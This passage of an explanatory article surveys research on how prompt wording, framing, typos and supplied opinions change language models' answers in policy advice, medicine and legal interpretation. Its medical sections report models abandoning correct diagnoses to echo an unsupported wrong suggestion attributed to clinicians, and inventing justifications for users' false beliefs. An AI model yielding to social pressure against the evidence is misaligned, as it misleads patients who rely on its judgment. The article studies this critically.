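# How Prompt Wording and Supplied Context Change a Language Model's Answers, and How to Specify Expert Tasks

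## What a prompt contains and how its effect on the answer is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. The prompt is everything the model receives before it begins its answer, including the question or instruction, any accompanying documents, and the earlier messages of the conversation. The facts, files and background in a prompt make up its context. Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's answer changes when the prompt changes. Some sensitivity is necessary, because different requests need different answers. It is a problem when rewording a request changes the answer even though the task is the same. A person who sees only one reply cannot tell from it that another wording would have produced a different answer.

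In October 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo published a study of climate advice from six chatbots. It used pairs of prompts that presented a plan either as new or as already in place. In one pair, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks about requiring wind turbines to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause when it was a new proposal, but recommended keeping it when it was already policy and the staffer asked whether to repeal it. Across all six chatbots, the answers favored the plan about 34% of the time when it was new and about 70% of the time when it was already in place. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports the same figures.

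The researchers wrote 24 base scenarios and varied the trade-off in each from 1% to 100% in one-point steps. Every version came in two forms, one for a new plan and one for a plan already in force, which made 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 answers in total. A separate AI model sorted the answers into "proceed," "backtrack" and "unclear," and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a "proceed" answer were 7.5 times higher for existing plans, though the rate only roughly doubled. The two pooled percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares answers within scenarios. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. But recipe and home heating advice in the same study showed no clear lean toward the status quo.

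### From the prompt to the next word

A model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes the steps. The model first converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and adds a signal for its position. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every list using information from its own position and the ones before it. By the last layer, the list at the final position (its "hidden state") carries information from the whole prompt. The model uses that list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

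Any change to the prompt, even a capital letter, can change the probabilities. Whether it changes the visible answer depends on how close the probabilities of the possible answers were. A small shift does nothing if "yes" has a probability of 99%, but it can reverse the answer if "yes" has 51% and "no" has 49%. The rest of the reply tends to follow the chosen token, because that token becomes part of the text. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers each time it is run. This variation is separate from prompt sensitivity, but the two are easy to confuse.

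Liu and Chu relate a change of wording to a change of probability with a first-order Taylor expansion, the standard way of approximating a complicated function by a straight line near one point:

$$f(\mathbf{h}_1) - f(\mathbf{h}_0) = \nabla f(\mathbf{h}_0)^{\top} \Delta \mathbf{h} + \mathcal{O}(\lVert \Delta \mathbf{h} \rVert^2)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ are lists of $D$ numbers that represent the original prompt and the reworded prompt inside the model, and $\Delta \mathbf{h}$ is the difference $\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0$. The next token under study is $y_t$, which is the correct answer in most of the paper's tests. The model gives this token probability $\pi(y_t \mid \mathbf{h})$, and $f(\mathbf{h})$ is the logarithm of that probability. The gradient $\nabla f(\mathbf{h}_0)$ is a list of $D$ slopes, each of which is the rate at which the log probability changes as one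 of the numbers in $\mathbf{h}_0$ changes. The symbol $\top$ means to multiply each slope by the matching difference and add the results. The last term is the error of the straight-line approximation, which becomes negligible when the two representations are close together.

In an invented example, the representation has two entries, with slopes of 0.5 and −0.2, and rewording the prompt raises both entries by 1. If we ignore the error term, the log probability rises by 0.3, which multiplies the probability by about 1.35. An answer that had a 40% chance now has about a 54% chance.

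Dropping the error term also gives an upper limit on the change:

$$\lvert f(\mathbf{h}_1) - f(\mathbf{h}_0) \rvert \le \lVert \nabla f(\mathbf{h}_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta \mathbf{h} \rVert$$

The left side is the size of the change in log probability, and the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers. Two prompts with the same meaning must therefore get nearly the same answer if the model represents them almost identically. Liu and Chu found that it does not represent them that way. In an image classifier they used for comparison, the representations of pictures of the same kind move closer together through most of the layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near 0 to about 70 across the layers. A high limit allows a large change in the answer but doesn't force one, so a second experiment matters more. When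 they set the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the measured sensitivity fell. These results call for caution because a straight-line approximation gets worse as the two points move apart, and the largest model they tested had about 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Which changes ought to change the answer

Whether a change of answer is a fault depends on how the prompt changed. In the wind turbine example, the staffer might write "stop temporarily" instead of "pause." This is a meaning-preserving change, so a good answer should stay the same. If the staffer adds that the turbines stand on the main route of an endangered species, that is new information, and a good answer should take it into account. Putting the birds before the emissions is a reordering, which should make no difference unless the order itself conveys a fact, such as which event happened first.

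The staffer might also state a goal, such as "I want this policy to pass." A goal can properly change the kind of document the model writes, such as a speech in favor of the pause instead of an assessment of it, but it should not change the number of birds or the estimated cost. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compared requests for arguments with requests for advice on public policy questions. When the prompt asked for an argument on one side, every model produced it almost regardless of its default position. When the prompt asked for advice on the same topics, the models responded less to the user's stated preference, while the influence of their default positions stayed about the same.

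The Waterloo example is hard to classify as pure framing, which changes how a question presents its subject but not the facts, because "already in place" is also a fact. A careful adviser might infer from it that people have adapted to the policy and that repeal would be disruptive. Experimenters can rule out that inference by stating in the prompt that the labels are random and that switching is free. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that several status quo and default effects were small under those conditions, although advice in the prompt still had a large effect. These were different tests, so they do not overturn the 70% and 34% figures, but they make it plausible that part of the gap reflects what the models inferred from the existence of a policy.

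A request can also leave the right answer unsettled because it is ambiguous or underspecified. An ambiguous request has more than one reading. For example, a "biweekly" report may be due twice a week or every two weeks. An underspecified request lacks something the task needs. "Draft a reply to this customer's complaint" is clear English, but if the prompt doesn't include the firm's refund policy, the model has to guess it or ask. Rewording can remove an ambiguity, but a missing policy has to be supplied. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, makes a related distinction between prompt sensitivity, where equivalent versions of a task produce different behavior, and "specification fragility," where the task description is itself incomplete, implicit or ambiguous.

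### Three measures and a worked example

Run-to-run agreement is the simplest measure. A researcher submits the same prompt several times, compares every pair of answers, and reports the share of pairs that match. Agreement across wordings uses the same calculation on answers to differently worded versions of one question. Neither measure requires knowing the correct answer, so both are practical for a professional with a new problem.

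The spread between the best and worst prompt does require an answer key. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, defined it as

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D}) - \min_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D})$$

where $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ are the different versions of the prompt, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test questions, and $m$ is a score, usually the percentage of correct answers.

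These measures can give very different impressions of the same model. In this invented example, a model answers four questions, each in three wordings, and the correct answer is always "yes." The researcher submits each prompt ten times, and the model's answer to that prompt never changes.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
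| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |

Run-to-run agreement is 100%. Each wording gets three of the four questions right, so accuracy is 75% for every wording and the spread is zero. But on each of questions 1 to 3, only one of the three pairs of wordings agrees. All three pairs agree on question 4, so agreement across wordings is 6 out of 12, or 50%. If all three wrong answers had come from wording C, agreement across wordings would still be 50%, but accuracy would be 100%, 100% and 25%, a spread of 75 points.

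Real models show something like the first pattern. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and found that one wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example. The combination of a particular wording with a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability at the level of single examples, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A user who looks for the one best phrasing is therefore likely to be disappointed. Repeating one prompt ten times tests only the random choice of tokens.

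### Formatting, paraphrases and the scoring objection

The studies that made prompt sensitivity widely known tested models that are now outdated. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting: capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after a label, and the numbering style of the options. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks and found a median spread of 7.5 percentage points across formats. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Formats that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so no single format suited every model.

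Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested how paraphrasing instructions affects performance. They evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks using about 5,000 paraphrases, for a total of some 6.5 million instances. Changing the word "excludes" to "lacks" cut the average performance of one version of the model Flan-T5 by 28% and raised that of a larger version by 46%. On one task a model ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another, so a published ranking may be a poor guide for choosing between models.

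Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the effect came from rigid scoring rather than from the models. Many tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted options instead of assessing what it writes, or they look for an exact string of characters. They can therefore mark a correct answer as wrong because it came in an unexpected form. Sclar and colleagues used the first method for their main results, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching for most of their tasks.

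Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and had another language model judge whether each response matched the correct answer in meaning. This sometimes gave very different results from conventional scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation across templates of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The two methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where the conventional scorer already recognized equivalent expressions. This is good evidence that the differences elsewhere came from errors in conventional scoring.

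Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same across all 12 for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They treat this as a high rate of agreement, but for about a quarter of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Random choice of tokens is unlikely to explain this, because the models always took the most probable one. A stable average can hide these changes, as in the table above. The average may be enough for a benchmark designer, but someone asking one question with one wording needs to know about the individual answer.

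Later work supports a modest version of the objection. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) introduces a method that scores each answer option by its best-scoring paraphrase. The method narrowed the measured gaps by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

### Pairs with a fixed logical relation

Better scoring does not fix faulty paraphrases. Annotators in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues rejected 10% of the automatic paraphrases for one benchmark and about 16% for another. Even a natural-sounding paraphrase may ask something slightly different. For example, an engineer could honestly answer yes to both "Is this bridge safe?" and "Does this bridge carry any risk?" If two wordings permit different readings, different answers to them are weak evidence of a fault in the model.

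*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) avoids this by using statements whose logical relation is known in advance. In one of its 14 dilemmas, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model must agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, in a separate prompt, with "He should not rob the store." It cannot coherently agree with both. It could reject both if it held that robbing the store was permissible but not required (the statements are contraries, not contradictories). Human coders read 198 of the responses and found only one that took this position.

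The audit sampled 16 models 30 times on each combination of dilemma and framing. Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest endorsement rate across framings minus the lowest, so 0 is perfect stability and 1 is complete reversal. Small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, endorsed the action 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not," which means they mostly disagreed with whichever statement they received. American commercial models endorsed it 25% and 34% of the time, and Chinese ones 37% and 21%. The index, which also covered two more complicated framings, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for Phi-4-mini. Removing the randomness from the models' output did not reduce the index.

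The same scoring problem occurs here, and Elkins and Chun measured it. Of 102 coded responses that counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) were not endorsements on a human reading. In 13% of all the coded responses, the explanation contradicted the model's decision. With the human labels and all models pooled, endorsement was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not." That gap is much smaller than one would expect from the headline figures for the small models, though shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out when models are pooled.

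Arithmetic, like logic, can determine how two prompts are related. For example, saying that 90% of patients survive a treatment is equivalent to saying that 10% do not. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) builds a benchmark from such pairs and tests whether a model's recommendations differ between the two wordings by more than they vary from run to run, which is the right comparison.

### What newer models do

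*Brittlebench* (2026) found that commercial frontier models still lost accuracy when researchers altered their prompts, about as much as open-weight models did. Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly robust to padding in the prompt but lost accuracy when the changes affected individual words or added context. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites some work in which larger models were comparatively robust, and other work in which high-performing models still did much worse on their least favorable prompts, which were hard to predict.

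In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke 50 open models' scores for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, then made small changes to the prompt template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers." In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed substantially even when the final answer did not. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in instruction-trained models, and when prompts included worked examples. An unchanged answer may therefore be less stable than it appears, although most users care mainly about the answer.

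By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that rewording did not reliably change how often any of four models put the living subject first in choices such as whether to bring a watercolor or a dog in a waterproof coat out of the rain. Another model rewrote all 285 prompts in natural English, and automated judges discarded any rewrite that failed a check, which left 262. The four models then answered each remaining rewrite four times. The careful vetting probably explains part of the contrast with *Brittlebench*, which included cruder changes to the text. The result also concerns rates over the whole set of prompts, which can hold steady while answers to individual prompts change in both directions.

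## Medicine: the same evidence behind differently worded questions

Patients need the same facts whether they ask if a treatment works or if it fails. If a chatbot answers the two questions differently, the wording may be the cause, or each question may have led the model to different studies. Researchers can separate these explanations by putting the same evidence into both prompts, as Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did in *This Treatment Works, Right?* with eight models and 6,614 pairs of questions.

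### Positive and negative questions about the same trials

The questions came from reviews by Cochrane, an organization that collects and assesses trials of medical treatments. Yun and colleagues kept reviews for which they had the abstract (a short summary) of every trial. A small language model then identified the main treatment and condition in 368 of these reviews, and the researchers inserted these terms into matched templates. One pair is "How effective is amantadine for fatigue in multiple sclerosis?" and "How ineffective is amantadine for fatigue in multiple sclerosis?" Other pairs are about safety or cost, or mention the opinion of a relative, a website or a doctor.

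Each model received the question together with the abstracts of the trials in that review, about five on average. Its instructions were to answer in about 150 words and cite the trials. This setup imitates retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, but here the documents stayed the same however the question was worded.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each answer by its conclusion about the evidence. For amantadine, the label recorded whether the share of patients whose fatigue improved was higher than with a placebo, lower, the same, or uncertain. Two answers counted as agreeing only if they received the same label. "Higher" and "uncertain" therefore disagreed just as much as "higher" and "lower," so some of the conclusions that Yun and colleagues call contradictory are only mildly different.

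For comparison, the researchers asked the positive question twice and measured how often those two answers agreed. The averages across the eight models were:

| Type of question | Positive question asked twice | Positive and negative versions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% |
| Questions in plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% |

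Most of the disagreement was run-to-run variation. Even when the question was identical, 23.8% of pairs disagreed, and opposite framing raised this to 28.0%, or about one extra disagreement in every 24 pairs. But the increase appeared in all eight models, and it was largest for the "How effective" and "How ineffective" pair, where the negative version presupposes that the treatment does poorly.

The gap grew from 3.0 percentage points for single questions to 7.7 points in conversations. In each conversation, the user first asked how effective or ineffective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials. In the third message, the user concluded that they should or shouldn't get the treatment and asked the model to confirm this. In the last, the user thanked the model for recommending the treatment or advising against it, regardless of what the model had said.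 The gap generally widened with each message, except for GPT-5.1 and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B (a small medical model). The testimonials are new claims, so the conversations changed more than the framing, but such claims are no reason to change a summary of what the trials found.

Plain language made no measurable difference to the framing effect. In one example, "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" became "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer." This may be because the abstracts were fixed, whereas in ordinary use a plainly worded question could retrieve different documents. A reader would not have noticed the framing effect by checking sources, because answers to opposite questions cited nearly the same trials and figures as answers to the same question asked twice.

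The measurement has weaknesses. Nobody systematically checked Gemini's labels by hand, and on a harder test of the same kind it chose the right label only two-thirds of the time. Random labeling errors would lower both columns of the table, so they are unlikely to have created the gap on their own. More seriously, the researchers repeated only the positive question. If negative questions produce more variable answers, part of the gap reflects that variability and not a change of direction. Some pairs also ask different things. Some studies can show that a treatment is good for a condition and others that it is harmful, so an honest answer to both questions could be yes. The experiment is good evidence of a small framing effect, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

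### Typing errors, tone and layout

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested changes that, unlike framing, mostly had nothing to do with the subject of the question. They took 61 messages attached to summaries of cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, and made nine altered versions of each. Simple code added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the text entirely in lowercase or capitals. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages in an uncertain or "colorful" (more dramatic) tone, or swapped or removed the patient's gender. The researchers left out conditions where gender matters medically.

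Four models answered each version three times. Llama-3-8B then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or use some other clinical resource. The researchers measured how often this advice changed and subtracted how often it changed when the original message was rerun.

Advice about managing at home changed most, with extra changes of 6.4 percentage points for added spaces, 7.0 for typing errors, 5.4 for capitals, 9.8 for an uncertain tone and 12.9 for a colorful one. Advice about seeing a clinician changed less, with extra changes of 0.9 to 5.4 points. The changes tended toward less care, and wrong advice to manage at home became about 4 points more common on average across the nine alterations. Gourabathina and colleagues judged these errors against clinicians' own answers, which they had for only some of the cases.

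The largest effect is also the hardest to interpret, because a human doctor might respond to tone as well. A dramatic message may suggest worse symptoms, and a hesitant one may suggest that the patient isn't sure of having them. Extra spaces give no such hint, so the smaller effect of 6.4 points is clearer evidence of a fault. After the researchers added spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

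In a second test, the same four models diagnosed 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology collections. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points under each of seven alterations, whether the case came as one description, a conversation or a summary.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, by Mahdi Alkaeed, is weaker evidence. It used 100 questions from medical entrance exams and five old models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and BioBERT. Some versions of the questions replaced medical terms with supposed synonyms, and others rearranged the sentences. The share of valid responses was 98% to 99% for the original questions, about 96% with replaced terms, and 93% to 95% with rearranged sentences. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original text but chose pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) after the rearrangement.

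Small changes of phrasing may produce harmful advice, as Alkaeed concludes, but the measured loss is about five questions in a hundred, and some replacements changed the meaning. For example, "auscultation," the act of listening to sounds inside the body, became "stethoscope," an instrument. The study also relied partly on text-similarity scores, which Alkaeed acknowledges can miss a "not" that reverses a diagnosis.

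### A wrong diagnosis from clinicians or neighbors

People who consult a chatbot often mention what someone else has told them. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, tested how much the source of such a claim affects a model's diagnosis. They presented each of 1,035 diagnostic cases over several messages, in a fixed order. After the last finding, the model gave a diagnosis or, if it judged the information insufficient, abstained. The next message proposed a wrong diagnosis and asked the model to reconsider. In one version the proposal came from "several experienced clinicians," and in the other from neighbors without medical training. Both versions proposed the same wrong diagnosis and added no clinical findings.

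On a set of 99 cases written by dermatologists, average final accuracy across seven models was 61.0% after the neighbors' suggestion and 34.1% after the clinicians'. Results for all the cases show how much the models differed:

| Model | Accuracy with no suggestion | After neighbors' suggestion | After clinicians' suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2% | 54.9% | 50.2% |
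| Qwen3-4B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.4% | 61.8% | 25.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.7% | 40.6% | 20.9% |
| Med42-70B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 20.1% |
| Med42-8B | 46.2% | 42.3% | 7.7% |

The last four are medical models, and they lost the most. The neighbors made little difference to any model.

The models more often responded to the conflict by changing to a wrong answer than by abstaining. GPT-5-mini gave up 159 correct diagnoses after receiving the clinicians' suggestion. It abstained in 43 of these cases and gave a wrong diagnosis in the other 116, about 88% of which matched the clinicians' suggestion. It gave up only 20 correct diagnoses when the suggestion came from the neighbors.

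The two messages differed in more than their source. The clinicians had "independently reviewed this case" and "concluded" that a particular diagnosis was right, while the neighbors only "agreed that they think" so. The gap could therefore come from the clinicians' expertise, their certainty or their claim to have reviewed the case. To isolate the effect of the source, Fang and colleagues ran a control with GPT-5-mini in which they kept the earlier conversation, the wrong diagnosis and the wording of the advice the same, and changed only the description of who gave it. Final accuracy was 64.9% when the advice was attributed to clinicians and 71.8% when it was attributed to laypeople.

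So the source matters by itself, but the gap in the control is 7 points, about half the 14-point gap in the main comparison for the same model. Fang and colleagues did not run this control on the other six models, so much of the medical models' large losses may come from the rest of the wording.

The accuracies in the table are probably too high. GPT-5-mini judged whether a diagnosis matched the reference answer when simpler rules couldn't settle it, and two resident physicians who reviewed a sample confirmed only 69% of the matches it had accepted. The comparison between sources is more reliable, because clinicians' advice also lowered accuracy more than neighbors' advice in all seven models when the researchers scored the answers by the rules alone.

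However, laypeople's opinions aren't always harmless. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each under 16 conditions. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* reports that in borderline cases, a passing remark that friends weren't worried about the symptoms made less urgent advice much more likely, with an odds ratio of 11.7. An odds ratio that large would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to about 57%.

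The neighbors in *ROUNDS* may have had less influence because the prompt stressed their lack of training, or because a borderline decision is easier to change. A friend who has seen the patient may also know something about how ill the patient looks. The test of ChatGPT Health found no significant effect of the patient's race or gender, unlike *The Medium is the Message*, which tested older models.

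### When deferring to a clinician is reasonable

A competent clinician's opinion is evidence, even when it comes without new findings. Suppose a model has narrowed a case to two diseases, with a probability of 75% for A and 25% for B. A clinician who picks the right disease in 80% of such cases says it is B. If the clinician's mistakes are independent of the model's, the opinion favors B by 4 to 1, which changes the odds from 3 to 1 for A to 4 to 3 for B. B now has a probability of about 57%, so the model should change its answer. If several independent clinicians said B, the model would have a stronger reason to change it.

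By this standard, some of the changed answers in *ROUNDS* were reasonable. In this comparison, *ROUNDS* always attributed a wrong diagnosis to the clinicians, so every model that trusted them lost accuracy. When the prompt instead described a panel of five clinicians, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 64% when one of them supported the correct diagnosis to 90% when four did. A model that treats each opinion as evidence should behave roughly this way.

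But the results also seem to show something worse than sensible deference. The model had only the user's word that the clinicians existed. They gave no reasons and pointed to no finding that the model had overlooked, and the model already had all the evidence in the case. A model that weighed their opinion against that evidence would keep its diagnosis when the findings were decisive. Med42-8B kept so few of its diagnoses that its accuracy fell from 46% to 8%, so it seems much more likely that it copied the clinicians' opinion than that it weighed it.

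Someone who asks for a second opinion needs a judgment that doesn't simply depend on the first. If the model repeats what the first clinician said, the user may take the agreement as confirmation when it adds nothing. It is safer to ask for the diagnosis in a conversation that doesn't mention the first opinion, then compare the two.

In the study by Yun and colleagues, Gemini assessed what treatment trials had found. A patient's doctor may know about an allergy or another illness, which is a good reason to change the advice to that patient but not to change the assessment of the trials. Deference also can't explain why an extra space changes a recommendation, since no one's opinion is involved.

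### Facts that users leave out

All of these experiments gave the models a prepared description of the case, but members of the public have to write their own. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each participant played the patient and had to decide what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind that choice. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites.

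When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and were worse at naming conditions.

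Missing facts explain only part of this gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, or about 69% on average, which is 26 points below their success rate with the full scenario. The success rate dropped by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. Even if omitted facts caused the entire first drop, they would directly account for at most about 43% of the gap.

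The true share is probably lower, because the models also misread some messages, and some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. But a vague description can also make the right condition hard to pick out from the wrong ones, so omissions may have contributed to the second drop too. The trial did not directly measure how much omissions contributed.

Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations for missing information. In 16 of them the first message was incomplete, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario asked about pain without giving its location, severity or frequency, which is underspecification rather than poor wording.

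Even when the models had enough information, the participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' full list.

One pair of conversations shows how hard it can be to tell a change of wording from a missing fact. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent advice on very similar messages, but only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important sign of bleeding around the brain, the correct diagnosis,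 so this missing detail may explain why the answers differed. The first answer was still dangerous, because the symptoms in that message could also indicate meningitis.

Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. So patients can supply much of the information a diagnosis needs if someone asks for it.

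According to *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability*, models lost the most accuracy when a prompt lacked physical examination findings or test results. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) advises users of GPT-4o to include the full history, examination findings and test results, and to word outside opinions tentatively. A clinician with a patient's file can follow this advice, but someone at home with a headache won't have most of this information.

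### Whether stronger models do better

The evidence on this is mixed, and most of it concerns old models. *The Medium is the Message* tested GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, and the Oxford trial collected its data in 2024. Yun and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, two sizes of Qwen3 and two of HuatuoGPT-o1. They also tested two newer commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed the framing effect too. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

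In *ROUNDS*, greater diagnostic accuracy did not make models better at resisting bad advice. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate of the seven models, but it had a wider gap between its results with neighbors and with clinicians than GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B did. In both medical families, the larger model had the wider gap. This is partly because a more accurate model has more correct answers that bad advice can change. Fang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 cases. Its accuracy was 84% with no suggestion, 76% after suggestions from neighbors and 68% after suggestions from clinicians. The difference between the two sources is only four cases, too few to show much about how stronger models behave.

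*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites work in which larger models were better at resisting users' false beliefs, while models trained to reason sometimes made up justifications for those beliefs. In one of the paper's own tests, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, first gave the correct diagnosis but within one turn replaced it with "Vorliera syndrome," a disease the researchers had invented.

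More medical knowledge could help only a little with the problem in the Oxford trial, because the models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario. They would need to get better at asking about missing symptoms and making clear which suggestion matters most. Tests with simulated patients may not show whether the models have improved. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did, and its results in each scenario did not predict the real participants' results.

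## Law: one insurance question asked in nine forms

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, rebuilt a client's trampoline to sit level with the lawn. He dug a pit, drained it, lined it with retaining walls and topped the walls with wood. A few years later a girl fell off the trampoline and struck her face on the wood, and her father sued. Snell's liability insurance applied only to injuries that arose from "landscaping," which the policy did not define, and his insurer refused to defend him. The trial court sided with the insurer, partly because the everyday meaning of "landscaping" does not include installing a trampoline (Branch 2024, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*).

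American judges call this a word's ordinary meaning, which is what ordinary speakers of English would take it to mean in context. They usually look for it in dictionaries, and occasionally in surveys or large collections of text. Because ordinary meaning depends on how people use a word, researchers can check a model's answers against ordinary people's.

In May 2024, three appeals judges upheld the result without deciding what "landscaping" means. Snell's insurance application had asked whether he built or put up any recreational or playground equipment, and he had checked "No." Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so his answer settled the case.

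### A judge's questions to two chatbots

One of the three judges, Kevin Newsom, had spent hours on the word "landscaping" before it became clear that the application would settle the matter. In a concurring opinion, he writes that dictionaries left him unsure whether landscaping has to involve plants or be decorative. One of his clerks asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and the reply included paths, fences and water features, built for looks or for use. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard answered that it depends on the definition. A broad one, covering any change to the visible features of land, would include the trampoline, but a narrower one about plants would not.

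Newsom argued that chatbots might help because their models train on hundreds of billions of words, from novels to comment threads, and so may predict how people ordinarily use a word. Chatbots are also cheap and open to anyone, while a court has no time to run a survey. A judge who publishes prompts and replies also reveals more than one who picks a dictionary definition without explaining the choice. He wanted chatbots to supplement dictionaries and other tools, and he rejected simply applying a chatbot's answer to a case.

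He also listed problems, including invented facts, speech that never reaches the internet, and lawyers who might keep changing the prompt until they get the answer they want. As a remedy, he proposed trying several prompts and models and reporting the whole range of results. In hindsight he preferred his first question to the second, because he thought a model was better suited to describing how people use a word than to applying it to particular facts. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, the issue was whether "physically restrained" covers someone who stays put because of a threat with a gun, and he asked chatbots about the phrase.

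### Nine ways to ask whether John is covered

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the form of such a question matters, using 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In an earlier study, 1,338 American native speakers of English had judged whether the policyholder in these scenarios was covered, with about 30 judgments per scenario. The 2025 study put the same scenarios to GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters.

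Each prompt gave the policy's wording, described the loss, told the model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand the key word, and ended with one of nine questions. The table shows shortened versions of the nine questions for a version of the trampoline case with a contractor named John. The last column gives the share of verdicts under each form that differed from the verdict the same model gave under most of the nine forms. These shares are calculated from the paper's counts and cover all the models and scenarios.

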